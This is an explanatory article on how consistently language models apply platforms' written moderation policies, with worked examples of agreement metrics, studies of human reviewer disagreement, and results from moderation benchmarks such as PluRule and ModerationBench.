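# How consistently language models enforce written rules on people, and how their decisions can be appealed

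## How a model applies a written policy, and how agreement is measured

Content moderation means finding the posts and accounts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Every large platform has a written policy that sets out, in ordinary language, what users may not do and which exceptions apply. For most of the history of social media, human reviewers applied these policies, helped by software trained on their past decisions. Platforms can now also give a post and the text of the policy to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and use the model's answer as the decision.

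This makes rules easy to change, because someone only has to edit a document. But the decision may depend on things unrelated to the rule, such as how a sentence in the policy is phrased or which language a user writes in. A person who loses a post or an account to a mistaken decision also needs a way to get it reversed. To judge how serious these problems are, readers need to know the steps between a rule and a sanction on a post, and what researchers mean when they report that a model "agrees" with experts.

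### From the rule to the sanction

Suppose a woman writes on Facebook that a stranger shouted an ethnic slur at her, and she quotes the slur to condemn it. If the policy forbids slurs but lets people quote them for this purpose, her post complies. But whether it stays up depends on several steps, which Facebook's owner, Meta, describes on its transparency pages.

Meta calls its public policy the Community Standards, but reviewers have long worked from a more detailed text, which Facebook's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) made public for the first time. In response to a 2021 case before the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, Facebook committed to restoring a misplaced piece of guidance from 2017 and training its moderators on it. A reviewer who has never seen an exception can therefore remove a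 post that the policy was meant to allow.

According to Meta's *How review teams work*, automated tools find and remove a large amount of violating content, often before anyone sees it, and thousands of reviewers work through queues of posts that the tools missed or could not settle. Meta has also begun to use language models in this work. If the decision goes against the woman, Meta sends a notice to her feed and support inbox, according to its *Taking down violating content*.

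The removal may also earn her a strike, a mark against her account. Under the April 2025 version of Meta's *Counting strikes*, this depends on the severity of the content, its context and the date of the post. For most violations, Meta counts no strike against a post more than 90 days old, and all strikes expire after a year. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the penalties. The first strike usually brings a warning. With two to six strikes, the user loses particular features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time. The seventh blocks her from creating any content for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven and the tenth for thirty. Meta disables accounts that continue to break the rules after repeated warnings and restrictions, and it may disable an account after a single violation if it is among the most serious, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.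 A mistaken removal that adds a strike can therefore lead to a harsher penalty for another violation up to a year later.

Some users can remove a strike by completing an educational exercise, which Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* presents as help for people who broke a rule without meaning to. The woman in the example broke no rule, so her remedy is to appeal. According to Meta's *Appealed content*, she can use the notice to accept the decision or to disagree and request another review. If she requests one, Meta reviews the post again, and other people cannot see it in the meantime. If Meta finds that the post followed the rules, it restores the post and cancels the strike.

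Appeals produce a statistic of their own, the overturn rate:

overturn rate = decisions reversed on appeal ÷ decisions appealed

This figure covers only people who appealed, and counts as errors only the decisions that the second review judged to be wrong, so it is not the platform's overall error rate. The number of appeals is not a reliable guide to that rate either. Meta points out that a spam attack can lead to more removals, and so to more appeals, without raising the share of wrong decisions.

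### Three ways of deciding

Human reviewers apply the guidelines with little freedom. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes frontline reviewers on large platforms as largely not allowed to use discretion. Companies write the guidelines as black-and-white rules so that different reviewers will reach the same result, and the guidelines grow as companies try to cover each new edge case.

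A classifier, by contrast, is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples. Reviewers mark thousands of posts as violating or not, and training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output resembles their labels. Some of Meta's labels come from reviewers' ordinary work. Reviewers mark the policy behind each decision, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes how those marks feed back into the automated tools. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) stresses that the text of the policy never enters such a classifier. The classifier infers a boundary from what the violating posts have in common. If the training set included few posts that quote slurs to condemn them, the classifier has little basis for telling the woman's post from an attack. If the platform changes the rule, it needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier.

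With a language model, the policy goes in at the moment of decision. *Policy-as-prompt* is the name for giving the model the policy text as its instructions in place of training on labelled examples. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the mechanics compactly. The input, or prompt, strings together three pieces of text:

prompt = instruction + policy + content

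The model uses this to produce a label (violation or no violation), a probability for the label, and its reasoning. The platform acts if the probability of a violation reaches a threshold. Choosing that threshold is a policy decision, but the written policy doesn't specify it. With a higher threshold, the platform acts on fewer posts that follow the policy but misses more violations.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone may download and run, takes a developer's policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI built the internal tool behind these models by rewarding a model for matching expert judgments on policy-labelling tasks, so human decisions shaped how it applies any policy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning from the policy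 alone, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In its own systems, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends the language model only the content they flag, so posts they don't flag are never checked against the written policy.

A platform can also put past decisions in the prompt. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compare using written rules to civil law, which emphasises codified rules, and using past decisions to common law, which draws on earlier rulings. *Case as Judge* (2026) takes the common-law approach further with an editable library of precedents, so a platform can change its policy by changing the cases, without changing the model or the prompt.

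### The policy-as-prompt framework and its difficulties

The phrase policy-as-prompt comes from *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify. They distinguish *operationalisation*, turning an abstract policy into usable instructions, from *enforcement*, applying those instructions to content. In the older pipeline, a labelled dataset sits between the two. Its thousands of examples convey the policy redundantly, so one annotator's misreading tends to have little effect. Policy-as-prompt removes the dataset, so a single text has to convey the whole policy. Palla and colleagues see five difficulties with this approach.

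One difficulty is translating a written policy into a prompt. Policy teams used to refine a policy by watching where human annotators had trouble applying it, but a model's internal workings are still largely opaque. Teams can only check a prompt indirectly, by running it and comparing the model's decisions with those of experts.

Another is sensitivity to the prompt's form, which the Spotify researchers tested. They took 2,115 text descriptions from a music platform, mostly requests for playlists, which moderators had labelled, and had GPT-4o-mini sort them into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". They then reworked the prompt while keeping its meaning close to the original. One version changed the punctuation, one added bullet points and sections, one was concise, one was verbose, and one was worded for human annotators. The version with bullet points and sections scored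 highest and the verbose version lowest. The repunctuated and concise versions had accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%, a difference well within chance, but their accuracy differed within individual categories, and some requests received different labels under the two prompts.

Palla and colleagues connect this with *predictive multiplicity*, where two models or two prompts have the same overall score but make different mistakes. They are interchangeable for the platform, but not for a user whose post stays up under one and is removed under the other. The experiment was limited to one small model from 2024, one platform and short texts, and its accuracy figures are no guide to what current models can do. Whatever the model, though, equal overall scores do not imply that individual users are treated equally.

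The third difficulty is what the paper calls technological determinism. If models handle precise, structured rules best, platforms will tend to adopt such rules, whether or not they serve users. The paper supports this prediction with an analogy to American broadcasting codes of the 1950s and 1960s, which made local stations more alike, but offers no measurements. The fourth difficulty is organisational. Engineers who tune a prompt end up making policy, often with no training in it, while policy writers need to learn how models behave.

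The last difficulty, accountability, bears most directly on appeals. When a decision is wrong, it is hard to establish whether the fault lies in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation, or some interaction of the two. Small edits to the prompt can also change enforcement while the public rule stays the same. Palla and colleagues propose a library of hard cases, tests of how much reformatting changes decisions, and a "prompt genealogy", which logs every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Without a log like this, nobody handling an appeal could reconstruct which text the model was given when it made the decision.

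Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, doubt that better prompts can close the gap. A platform's policy is seldom the only instruction a model receives, and the model developer's own instructions take priority over it, so a platform that writes a hard rule is only adding another layer of instructions. They also argue that models cannot take responsibility for what they decide, and conclude that models should only assist or supplement human decisions, which users must be able to contest. Testing can show how much the layering of instructions matters in a given system, but it can't settle the argument about responsibility, which would apply even if the model never erred. One may reply that the platform is responsible whatever tool it uses, but then the platform has to be able to explain and correct the decision.

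### Rewriting a policy for a model

Policies that are clear to people often work badly as prompts. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) advised platforms to define every key term, split broad categories into narrow ones, and list what each category includes and excludes.

The two later used a similar format to train CoPE, a small model built to apply whatever policy it receives. Each policy has four parts: a definition of the harm, the content that violates the policy, the exceptions, and examples of borderline cases. Chakrabarti and colleagues aim for policies definite enough that independent readers reach the same answer. A ban on "offensive content about protected groups" does not meet this standard because a model can apply it using general associations about what offends people. If the policy instead bans calls for violence, defines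 violence, and lists the groups, the model has to use the text.

Their method for finding vague passages is worth setting out, since it turns the sensitivity that worried Palla and colleagues into a tool:

1. Write a policy, and have a language model rephrase it as thoroughly as possible without changing the meaning.
2. Label the same posts twice with an automated system, once under each version.
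3. Set aside the posts on which the labels match, and have people review the mismatches.
4. Revise the policy where the mismatches reveal an ambiguity, and repeat until the labels under the two versions agree closely (an F1 above 0.9, on the measure defined below).

The method saves a great deal of labour, but it misses mistakes that both versions produce, because nobody reviews a case when the labels match. It tests whether the wording is clear to the model, and clear wording can still fail to express what the policy's writers intended.

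To keep their policies definite, Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what the author intended. That is reasonable for training a model, but many real exceptions depend on these criteria, including the one that the woman who quotes a slur relies on. A drafter can approximate her intention with visible signs, for instance by exempting posts that describe the slur as wrong, but this will miss people who condemn it through irony or by quoting it without comment. Writing precise rules is hard even without this problem. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which accompanied the release of a set of teenage-safety policies written as prompts, says that experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, and that this results in gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement and overly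 broad filtering.

### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Researchers measure how well a model applies a policy by comparing its decisions with reference labels, which are decisions made by people, usually expert reviewers, about the same posts. For example, the experts might find that 30 of 1,000 posts break the rule. The model might flag 40 posts, of which the experts agree with 20.

| | Experts: breaks the rule | Experts: does not | Total |
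|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Model does not flag | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The four inner cells have standard names. The 20 correct flags are true positives (TP), the 20 mistaken ones false positives (FP), the 10 missed violations false negatives (FN), and the 950 posts that the model rightly left alone true negatives (TN). The simplest measure is the share of all posts on which model and experts agree:

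raw agreement = (TP + TN) ÷ all posts = (20 + 950) ÷ 1,000 = 97%

Raw agreement is nearly worthless as a measure when violations are this rare. A model that never flags anything also agrees with the experts on 97% of the posts, since it is right about the 970 harmless ones. The example's 3% violation rate is realistic. Majumdar and colleagues hand-labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and found that 2.7% were unsafe.

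Precision and recall leave the true negatives out:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 20 ÷ 40 = 50%

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 20 ÷ 30 = 67%

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the policy, and recall is the share of policy-breaking posts that the model flags. If a model flags 40 posts with a precision of 50% and the platform removes them all, 20 of the removals are wrongful, meaning that the posts did not break the policy. The 20 people who wrote those posts lose them and may also get a strike. People worried about unfair enforcement will therefore look at precision first, while those worried about abuse will look at recall.

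F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) = 40 ÷ 70 = 0.57

The model that never flags has a recall of 0 and an F1 of 0, and its precision is undefined because there are no flags to check. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) show that F1 equals "positive agreement", the agreement of two judges on positive cases. They also show that raw agreement is a weighted average of positive and negative agreement, with weights equal to the average share of posts that the two judges call positive and negative. Here the experts call 3% of posts positive and the model 4%, so the F1 of 0.57 has a weight of only 3.5%, and agreement on harmless posts has the other 96.5%.

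Cohen's kappa takes another route and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Imagine that the experts and the model each label posts at random, but keep their own rates of flagging. They would both flag a post with probability 0.03 × 0.04, and both pass it with probability 0.97 × 0.96:

chance agreement = 0.0012 + 0.9312 = 0.9324

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.97 − 0.9324) ÷ (1 − 0.9324) = 0.56

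Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The model that never flags has a kappa of 0 because its raw agreement, 0.97, equals the agreement expected by chance. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement, which many people find easier. The flagging model disagrees with the experts on 3% of posts, which is 44% of the 6.76% expected by chance.

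All these figures except recall depend on how common violations are. Suppose the same model is run on a test set in which half the posts break the rule, and it still catches two thirds of violations and flags about 2% of harmless posts. Its precision rises from 50% to 97%. A benchmark in which violations are more common than in ordinary use will therefore overstate the precision that users would experience.

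### Four questions about consistency

When people ask whether a model enforces a policy consistently, they may have any of four comparisons in mind.

| Question | What stays the same | What changes | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model agree with experts? | The post and the policy | Who decides | Precision, recall, F1, kappa |
| Does it agree with itself on a repeat run? | Everything in the prompt | Only the run | Repeat-run flip rate |
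| Does the decision survive a paraphrase? | The post and the policy's meaning | The policy's wording | Flip rate above the repeat-run rate |
| Does it survive a change of language? | The meaning of post and policy | The language of either | Flip rate, and precision and recall by language |

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when something irrelevant to the rule changes:

flip rate = posts whose decision changes ÷ all posts tested

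Repeat runs set the baseline for the other flip rates. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, and setting the temperature to zero is meant to switch that off, but outputs can still vary. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. It also cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 such runs of one large model produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because of how the hardware grouped requests into batches, and all 1,000 outputs became identical once the lab made the results independent of batching. Different texts can still give the same verdict, however, and only the verdict matters for moderation.

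Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, build this baseline into their measure. They study models that judge whether AI agents have followed a safety policy, but the arithmetic carries over to posts unchanged. They run the identical prompt three times and count how many of the three pairs of verdicts disagree, so that remove, remove, keep gives two disagreements out of three. The average over all items is the jitter. Then:

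excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − jitter

If 10% of decisions change under a new wording and 3% change when the model is rerun on identical input, the wording accounts for 7 percentage points. This is valid only if the new wording keeps the policy's meaning. Three annotators checked this for each rewrite, including whether the rule's scope and exceptions stayed the same.

A low flip rate can hide large changes in whose posts get flagged. In the example of 1,000 posts, a second wording of the policy could lead the model to make the same number of mistakes, 20 wrongful flags and 10 misses, but on entirely different posts. Both wordings would score 97% agreement, 50% precision, 67% recall and a kappa of 0.56, and the flip rate between them would be only 6%. Yet each wording would flag 40 posts, and only 10 posts would be flagged under both. This is the extreme case, and nothing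 suggests that real models behave so badly, but it shows why a flip rate over all posts should be reported with a separate figure for the posts that the model flags.

Decisions are harder to compare across languages because translation may change the meaning. A slur may be mild in one language and vicious in another, in which case a different decision is correct. Researchers also have to choose whether to translate the post, the policy or both, and each choice tests different abilities. Good results in English don't show whether a model is consistent across languages. Chakrabarti and colleagues evaluated CoPE only on American English, although its underlying model supports several languages.

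None of the three flip rates measures whether verdicts are correct. The model that never flags has a flip rate of zero in every wording and every language, and so would a model that ignored the policy. Weng and colleagues therefore add a test that switches from a strict policy to a lenient one and checks that verdicts become more lenient. A model that passes may still consistently get one exception wrong. For example, it might remove every post that contains a slur, including the one in which the woman reports what a stranger shouted at her. If her appeal sends the post back to the same model with the same prompt, she will almost certainly lose again because the model is consistent.

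## How often human reviewers disagree with one another

Precision, recall and kappa are all calculated as if the experts' labels were correct, but another expert might have labeled some posts differently. If two experts who follow the same policy disagree on one post in ten, a model that disagrees with one of them equally often may be applying the policy as well as either. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often experts disagree with each other.

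### Reversed decisions on Reddit

The largest recent body of evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit, under its own rules. For *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial. They kept only approvals and removals, a total of 4.27 million actions by 783 human moderators and 67 bots. They excluded everything after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the bots are mostly older and simpler tools than language models.

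A case counts as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. For example, a bot removes a comment, one moderator restores it, and another removes it again. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54% of all actions. If this means that 13.54% of actions were taken on disputed comments, the share of comments in dispute was smaller, at most about 8%, because every disputed comment involves at least two actions.

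In 87% of these disputes a bot acted first and a human last, so most were not disagreements between people. In nearly all of those cases, the bot had removed a comment and the human restored it. Many of the bots were keyword filters. One removed a comment by a self-described "europoor" because the word was on a list meant to catch racism. Another removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on its list for a banned topic. A moderator who restores such a comment is correcting a crude tool and doesn't need a view on what the rule means.

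How often human moderators disagreed with one another is less clear, because two of the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports that 53.86% of disputed cases involved only humans, but also that only 7.79% began and ended with a human, which every human-only case must do. Disputes among humans alone would make up about 7% of all actions by the first figure and about 1% by the second. The lower number is more plausible. If a typical dispute consists of one removal by a bot and one approval by a human, humans take about half the actions in disputed cases, so 53.86% is probably their share of those actions.

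Neither number measures how often two moderators would disagree if both judged every comment. *Venire* (2024), a paper on panel review for moderators, points out that logs mostly hold a single decision per comment because moderators seldom revisit old cases. A disagreement therefore appears in the log only if someone revisits the case. Some reversals also involve no disagreement. About 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole discussion under review, and when they reopen a discussion they may restore its comments in bulk.

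The logs are more informative about which decisions moderators dispute. Among comments with a usable stated reason, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment, suicide, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and brigading (descending on another subreddit to sway its discussions) were also more common among the disputed cases. Moderators rarely disputed decisions about formatting, links or spam. Alipour and colleagues suggest that the disputed categories depend more on context and the user's intent, whereas anyone can check whether a title is too long. Bad keyword lists in some subreddits must also explain part of the pattern.

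Alipour and colleagues then tested whether a comment's text predicts the final decision. Disputes among people were harder to predict than undisputed human decisions, and cases where a human had corrected a bot were easier. Six language models given the subreddit's rules showed a similar pattern. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, had an average F1 over the two possible decisions of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputes among people. Guessing would score about 0.5. The researchers conclude that better models are unlikely to help much. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the models they tested were small or older, and the moderator who made the final decision may have relied on the user's history or the surrounding conversation, which the models were not given.

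When one human moderator reversed another, the one who prevailed had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as more experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. Rank could explain it equally well, if junior moderators tend to leave their seniors' decisions alone.

### Trained reviewers under one written policy

A cleaner test is to have several trained people independently judge the same posts under the same policy. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) did this with 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers sorted each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, using Twitter's policy of the time to define "hateful". To catch inattention, the researchers hid four known examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if an annotator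 missed them.

Agreement was only moderate. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among three or more judges, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Some of the disagreement was about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral, which does not affect whether it broke the hate policy.

The same annotators also marked scams and adult content. They agreed on more than 97% of tweets in both categories, yet kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams. A short formula shows what this means for the people whose posts get flagged. If reviewers apply a label to a share *p* of posts, the chance that a second reviewer confirms a first reviewer's label is:

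confirmation rate = p + kappa × (1 − p)

When a violation is rare, *p* is close to zero and the confirmation rate is close to kappa. A second annotator would have confirmed about seven in ten adult-content labels, but only about one in four scam labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar gap between raw agreement (above 85%) and chance-corrected agreement (below 0.45) in four text-labelling tasks where positive labels were uncommon.

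People who specialise in reading policies agree more closely. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on public rules on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic content from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Two trained experts independently split the rules into single conditions and marked whether each one concerned the content, its setting or its purpose. Their kappa was 0.75 on this task and 0.76 on how the conditions interact, such as whether an exception overrides a ban. They mostly disagreed about whether a condition concerned setting or purpose, which are what exceptions usually depend on.

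Two experts also applied the rules to a sample of 450 cases, each an image with text. With any missing context added, the experts' verdicts on whether a post complied had an average F1 of 0.915 against the reference labels. However, Lu and colleagues had already removed the cases for which their experts could find no stable reading of the policy. The score therefore measures how well experts do on cases that have an agreed answer, while a platform also has to handle cases that have none.

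The highest agreement comes from *Beyond the Flag* (2026), in which three psychiatrists used one written rubric to sort posts into four levels of suicide risk. Each pair reached a kappa of about 0.94 to 0.96, but they compared only 20 posts, and this version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Each pair differed by one level on two or three posts. If a platform intervened at a particular level, that difference could decide whether it acted.

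### What a clearer policy can change

Low agreement can have several causes, and a single kappa does not distinguish between them. A reviewer may be careless. The policy may be vague, or the post may lack the information needed to apply it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls the first of these two problems "ambiguity" and the second "impossibility". Reviewers may also understand both the policy and the post but disagree because their values differ.

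The best evidence on vague rules is a randomised experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, and only their instructions differed. The last column below applies the confirmation formula to the results, assuming that "hateful" was the rarer label.

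| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Chance that a second annotator confirms "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 36% |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 32% |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 82% |

Annotators who received the short definition agreed with one another no more than those who gave their personal view. The two groups also disagreed about much the same tweets, which suggests that annotators with the definition still relied on their own judgment. The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. A smaller pilot in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) had a similar result. Annotators who applied the definition in Malta's criminal code directly had a kappa of 0.54, while those who answered a series of narrower questions had a kappa of 0.69. Agreement may be lower on other datasets, where more of the posts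 may be borderline. Tonneau and colleagues also gave their annotators a detailed codebook, and the agreement score was 0.50.

One way to detect carelessness is to check whether annotators are consistent with themselves, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends. An annotator with a settled but unusual view should give the same answer when shown the same post again, while a careless one may not.

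To see how much disagreement is error, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had expert annotators revisit their own disagreements about what 47 English Reddit comments implied. Depending on the question, error was the main reason for disagreement on 2% to 21% of the comments. On up to 34%, the annotators had given different answers that were all correct, and on up to 19% they accepted each other's readings as valid but still disagreed. They could not reconcile their answers on up to 9%. The sample is tiny, and it probably understates conflicts of values because it excludes every comment that only some annotators considered toxic.

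Some posts lack information that reviewers need, as when someone quotes a slur without comment. A policy can give reviewers a default for these cases, such as leaving the post up unless something in it shows approval. Reviewers would then agree more often, but they would know no more about the author's intentions, because no wording of the policy can supply that information.

The effect of a clearer policy is most debatable when reviewers disagree because their values differ. Röttger and colleagues distinguish "descriptive" labelling, which collects people's own beliefs, from "prescriptive" labelling, which asks everyone to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Content moderation is prescriptive, so a reviewer who finds a joke harmless still has to remove it if the policy forbids it. But *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) warns that training people to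 agree suppresses meaningful differences in how they interpret speech. This is a good reason to involve more kinds of people in writing the policy, but a weaker reason to let the outcome depend on which reviewer opens the case, because users cannot follow a rule that changes with the reviewer. Guidelines always have gaps, though, and reviewers fill them with their own judgment.

### Whether hard cases have an expert answer

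One could object that hard cases have no expert answer, and that the reference label only records the decision of whoever judged the case last. The way researchers produce these labels partly supports this objection. On Reddit, the label was whatever the last moderator did. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators discuss tweets that split them three ways, and their first author then checked every tweet that anyone had called hateful. Chakrabarti and colleagues worked to remove ambiguity from policies but still relied on their labellers' discretion to settle edge cases. When Majumdar and colleagues compared two models that had applied the same policy differently, human judges preferred one model's use of the policy in only 51% of the disagreements. Each time the Oversight Board reverses Meta, one group of specialists overrules another.

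Reviewers agree on many cases. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) accepts that borderline cases are inevitable but notes that people widely agree about others, both hateful and benign. The evidence supports this for rules about formatting and spam on Reddit, for much adult content, and even for hate speech when the guidelines are detailed enough. But claims that many cases are easy usually count all posts, most of which are harmless. People who lose a post or an account care about the posts that reviewers flag, and the confirmation rates above for those posts range from about one in four to about four in five. Whether an expert answer exists therefore depends a good deal on the rule, and a single figure for a whole platform would hide this.

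A model can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. Suppose that every post has a right answer, and that each of two experts finds it 90% of the time, making mistakes independently. The experts would agree with each other on 82% of posts (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong), while a model that is always right would agree with each of them on 90%. Against the majority vote of three such experts, the model would score 97%. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, they agree with each other more often, and the model's score against their majority vote falls.

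If a case has no right answer and experts split 60 to 40 on it, two experts picked at random will agree 52% of the time. A model that always gives the more popular answer will agree with a random expert 60% of the time, which is the highest rate any model can reach on such cases.

Errors in the labels also limit how well a model can score. For *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), two researchers rechecked 500 labels from professional policy raters, and a third helped settle disagreements. They thought that up to 2% of the comments the raters had flagged might comply with policy, and that 8% of those the raters had passed might violate it. If the researchers were right, a perfect model could score at most 92% for precision, because its correct flags on the missed violations would count as mistakes. The researchers were not trained raters, and they kept the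 original labels as their standard.

In ordinary traffic, where violations are rare, this limit can be much lower. If experts labelled 30 of 1,000 posts as violations but missed ten others, a perfect model would flag all 40, and its measured precision would be 75%. Someone has to reread the posts that only the model flagged before counting them as wrongful removals.

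## Benchmarks that compare models with human judgments

A benchmark is a fixed set of posts with reference labels, so anyone can run a model on the posts and count how often its labels match the reference labels. The reference labels may come from a platform's moderators, researchers or members of the community that a rule affects, and the same model can score very differently depending on which group's labels are used.

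### Reddit moderators as the standard

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, the descriptions and rules of 95 Reddit communities and asked which comments it would remove. For each community they used 500 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 500 that moderators had left up. In the median community, GPT-3.5 matched the moderators on 63.7% of comments, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 39.8%. About 87% of its mistakes were violations it missed.

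The precision looks good mainly because half of the test comments were violations. A model with these median scores flags about 8% of comments that follow the rules. If only 3% of a community's comments broke the rules, about 13% of the model's flags would be correct.

Accuracy varied widely between communities. It was 82% for r/movies but only 38.5% for r/askscience, where experts answer questions and a moderator often needs knowledge that the comment doesn't contain. The second figure is doubtful, because the precision (87%) and recall (11%) reported for r/askscience imply an accuracy of about 55% on an evenly split set. Kumar and colleagues also collected the rules years after the moderators had acted, so some decisions may have followed rules that had since changed.

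On the same test, median recall fell from 63% with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 40% with the June version, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. OpenAI's update would have made enforcement much more lenient even in a community that kept the same rules and prompt.

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger successor, with 13,371 pairs of comments from 1,989 Reddit communities. In each pair, a moderator had told one commenter which rule their comment broke. The other comment came from the same discussion and drew no response from a moderator. For each comment, the model receives the community's rules and must pick the broken one or answer "no rules broken". Always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 57.6% with high reasoning effort and access to the whole discussion.

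PluRule's task is harder than Kumar and colleagues', which only required a yes or no, so this doesn't mean that models got worse after 2023. In one PluRule example, a commenter tells another user "You must work for Dell" and then calls someone a "right wing a-hole". The moderator had cited a rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose "Respect other redditors", which counts as a mistake, although the comment arguably breaks both rules and either choice would lead to a sanction. The benchmark also leaves out deleted or removed comments whose text is missing from the archive, and these probably include many flagrant violations. A comment that drew no response may also be a violation that no moderator noticed.

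GPT-5.2's score varied by rule. It scored 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion, but only 43% on rules against low-effort comments, 44% on relevance and 47% on rules that require evidence. Showing it the discussion, the original post, the participants and any images, in addition to the comment, raised its overall score by less than three points. The model may therefore lack information about how a community's moderators interpret "low effort", which neither the rule nor the discussion spells out.

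### ModerationBench

Bluesky publishes the labels its moderation service attaches to posts, so researchers can score that service alongside language models. Majumdar and colleagues did this with ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from 2025, many with images.

| Set of 1,000 posts | How the researchers chose them | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Sampled evenly by month from all posts | 2.7% |
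| Moderated | Labelled by Bluesky, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled, but most similar to the Moderated posts | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations such as news media and universities | 0% |

In this benchmark, a post is "unsafe" if it should carry one of Bluesky's labels, such as "nudity", "rude" or "threat". Bluesky permits some of this material, including consensual adult content, as long as it is labeled. A wrong flag is therefore often a wrong label rather than a wrongful removal.

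Two of the paper's authors judged every post independently, with a kappa of 0.813, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They judged each post without the thread around it or the pages it linked to.

The models received the policy at four levels of detail. The shortest version contained only the label definitions, in 242 words. The second added the reasons behind the policy, from Bluesky's Community Guidelines. The third left out those reasons and added detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts. The fourth contained all three parts, in about 3,000 words. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

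The researchers had Claude Sonnet draft most of these detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, a company whose image classifier Bluesky relies on. Bluesky's own moderators use different rules, which Bluesky doesn't publish. Both the draft and the annotators' guidelines exempt crude language that attacks nobody, so some of the improvement may come from telling the models what the annotators had already agreed on.

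The next table shows the systems' published F1 scores on the Random posts, along with counts derived from the published precision, recall and flagging rates. Those rates all fit a set of 988 posts, 24 of them unsafe.

| System | Unsafe posts caught (of 24) | Harmless posts flagged (of 964) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
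| Llama 4 Scout | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral | 23 | 315 | 0.13 |

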